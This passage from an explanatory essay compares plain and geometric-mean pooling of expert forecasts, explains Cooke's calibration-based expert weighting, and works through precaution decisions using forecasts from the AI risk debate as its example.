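The average makes sense if we think one of the two experts has the right probability but have no idea which. The geometric mean gives more weight to very low forecasts. If the sceptic said 0.1% instead of 4%, the average would fall only from 22% to 20%, but the geometric mean would fall from 14.3% to 2.5%. This sensitivity is useful if the sceptic has good reasons for being so confident, but dangerous if the sceptic is overconfident. A single forecast of zero would make the pooled forecast zero, whatever everyone else said.

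The geometric mean handles new evidence more consistently than the plain average. Suppose both experts see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The insider's odds rise to 2 and the sceptic's to 1/8, and their geometric mean triples from 1/6 to 1/2, so we get the same result whether we pool the forecasts before or after the evidence arrives. The plain average gives 38.9% if the experts update before we pool, but 45.8% if we pool first and then update.

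The choice of averaging method matters most when experts are far apart. Pooling the final medians from the debate about AI risk, 20% and 0.12%, gives about 10% with the plain average and 1.7% with the geometric mean of the odds. Which is right depends on whether we think the sceptics had good grounds for such a low figure.

Both methods also ignore whether the experts used separate evidence. Suppose two experts start from even odds and each reaches 80% using separate evidence. Each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by 4, so together their evidence multiplies the odds by 16, and the combined forecast should be 94%. Either method would give 80%, which would be right only if the experts were using the same evidence.

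### Earning a weight

We don't have to treat both experts equally. If we give the insider a weight of 0.7 and the sceptic 0.3, the weighted average is:

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 4% = 29.2%

For the other method, we raise each expert's odds to the power of their weight and multiply:

(2/3)^0.7 × (1/24)^0.3 ≈ 0.290

Odds of 0.290 are a probability of about 22.5%.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts by their performance on test questions. Before asking about the uncertain quantity, researchers ask the experts questions from the same field whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, chosen so that the expert thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being below them.

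Over 20 questions, about one answer should fall below the low figures and about one above the high figures, with the other 18 split evenly above and below the middle figures. If six answers fall below the low figures and six above the high ones, the expert's ranges are much too narrow. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly by chance. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't do well just by giving very wide ones.

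Researchers multiply the two scores to get a weight, and can set the weight to zero for experts whose calibration is too poor. Suppose the insider scores 0.5 for calibration and 1.4 for information, and the sceptic scores 0.2 and 1.5. The products are 0.7 and 0.3, the weights in the example. Cooke's method averages the experts' forecasts using these weights, so it would give 29.2%.

This is much fairer than choosing weights by reputation, but it works only if the test questions require the same skill as the question we care about. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on forecasting by judgement covers political questions up to two years ahead. In one large project, the average question was open for 214 days. They cite a study by Tetlock and colleagues in which experts beat a simple extrapolation of past rates on some questions 25 years ahead, though they were much less accurate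 than over two years. Forecasting skill doesn't always disappear over longer periods, but we can't assume that someone who earns a weight of 0.7 on questions about next year deserves it on questions about 2050.

AI test questions can also favor people who always expect rapid progress, whether or not they are insiders. If all the questions come from a period of rapid progress, these people will earn high weights, and when progress slows, most of the weight will be on the wrong people. Questions about adoption, wages and output would test forecasts of AI's effects better than more benchmark scores would, though the answers take longer to arrive.

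### What to do while experts disagree

People often have to act before they can find out who was right. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit of money and will certainly prevent a loss of 10 units if the harmful effect would otherwise happen. It is worth buying if the chance of the harm is above 1/10, or 10%. The expected loss it prevents depends on whose forecast we use:

| Forecast | Chance of harm | Expected loss prevented | Worth a cost of 1? |
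|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 4% | 0.4 | No |
| Geometric mean | 14.3% | 1.43 | Yes |
| Plain average | 22% | 2.2 | Yes |
| Insider | 40% | 4.0 | Yes |

Both pooled forecasts are high enough to justify the precaution, so someone who gives the two experts equal weight doesn't need to decide which pooling method is better. Different weights could change the decision. If the sceptic's forecast had a weight of 0.7 and the insider's 0.3, the average would be 14.8% and the geometric mean 8.7%, and only the average would justify the precaution. The decision also depends on how well the precaution works. If it works only half the time, the chance of harm has to be above 20% to justify it, and only the equal-weight average and the insider's forecast are that high.

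When the possible loss is much larger, the disagreement may not matter. If a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 1%, and even the sceptic should want it. One sceptic in the AI risk debate wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity. *Big bang, low bar* similarly argues that when the possible harm is very large, we should take a warning seriously with much less support. As Alexander's starship example showed, not knowing whom to believe doesn't justify ignoring the warning.

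This doesn't justify every precaution against a frightening possibility. Slowing down AI could delay a medical treatment, for example, and that delay counts as a drawback. If a precaution's drawbacks add up to 20 and the loss it would prevent is 100, it is worth taking only if the probability of the loss is above 20%, and the insider and the sceptic disagree again about whether to take it. People who disagree about AI's future may still agree on precautions with small drawbacks, such as testing systems before release, but they need to settle more of their disagreement before they can agree on precautions with large ones.
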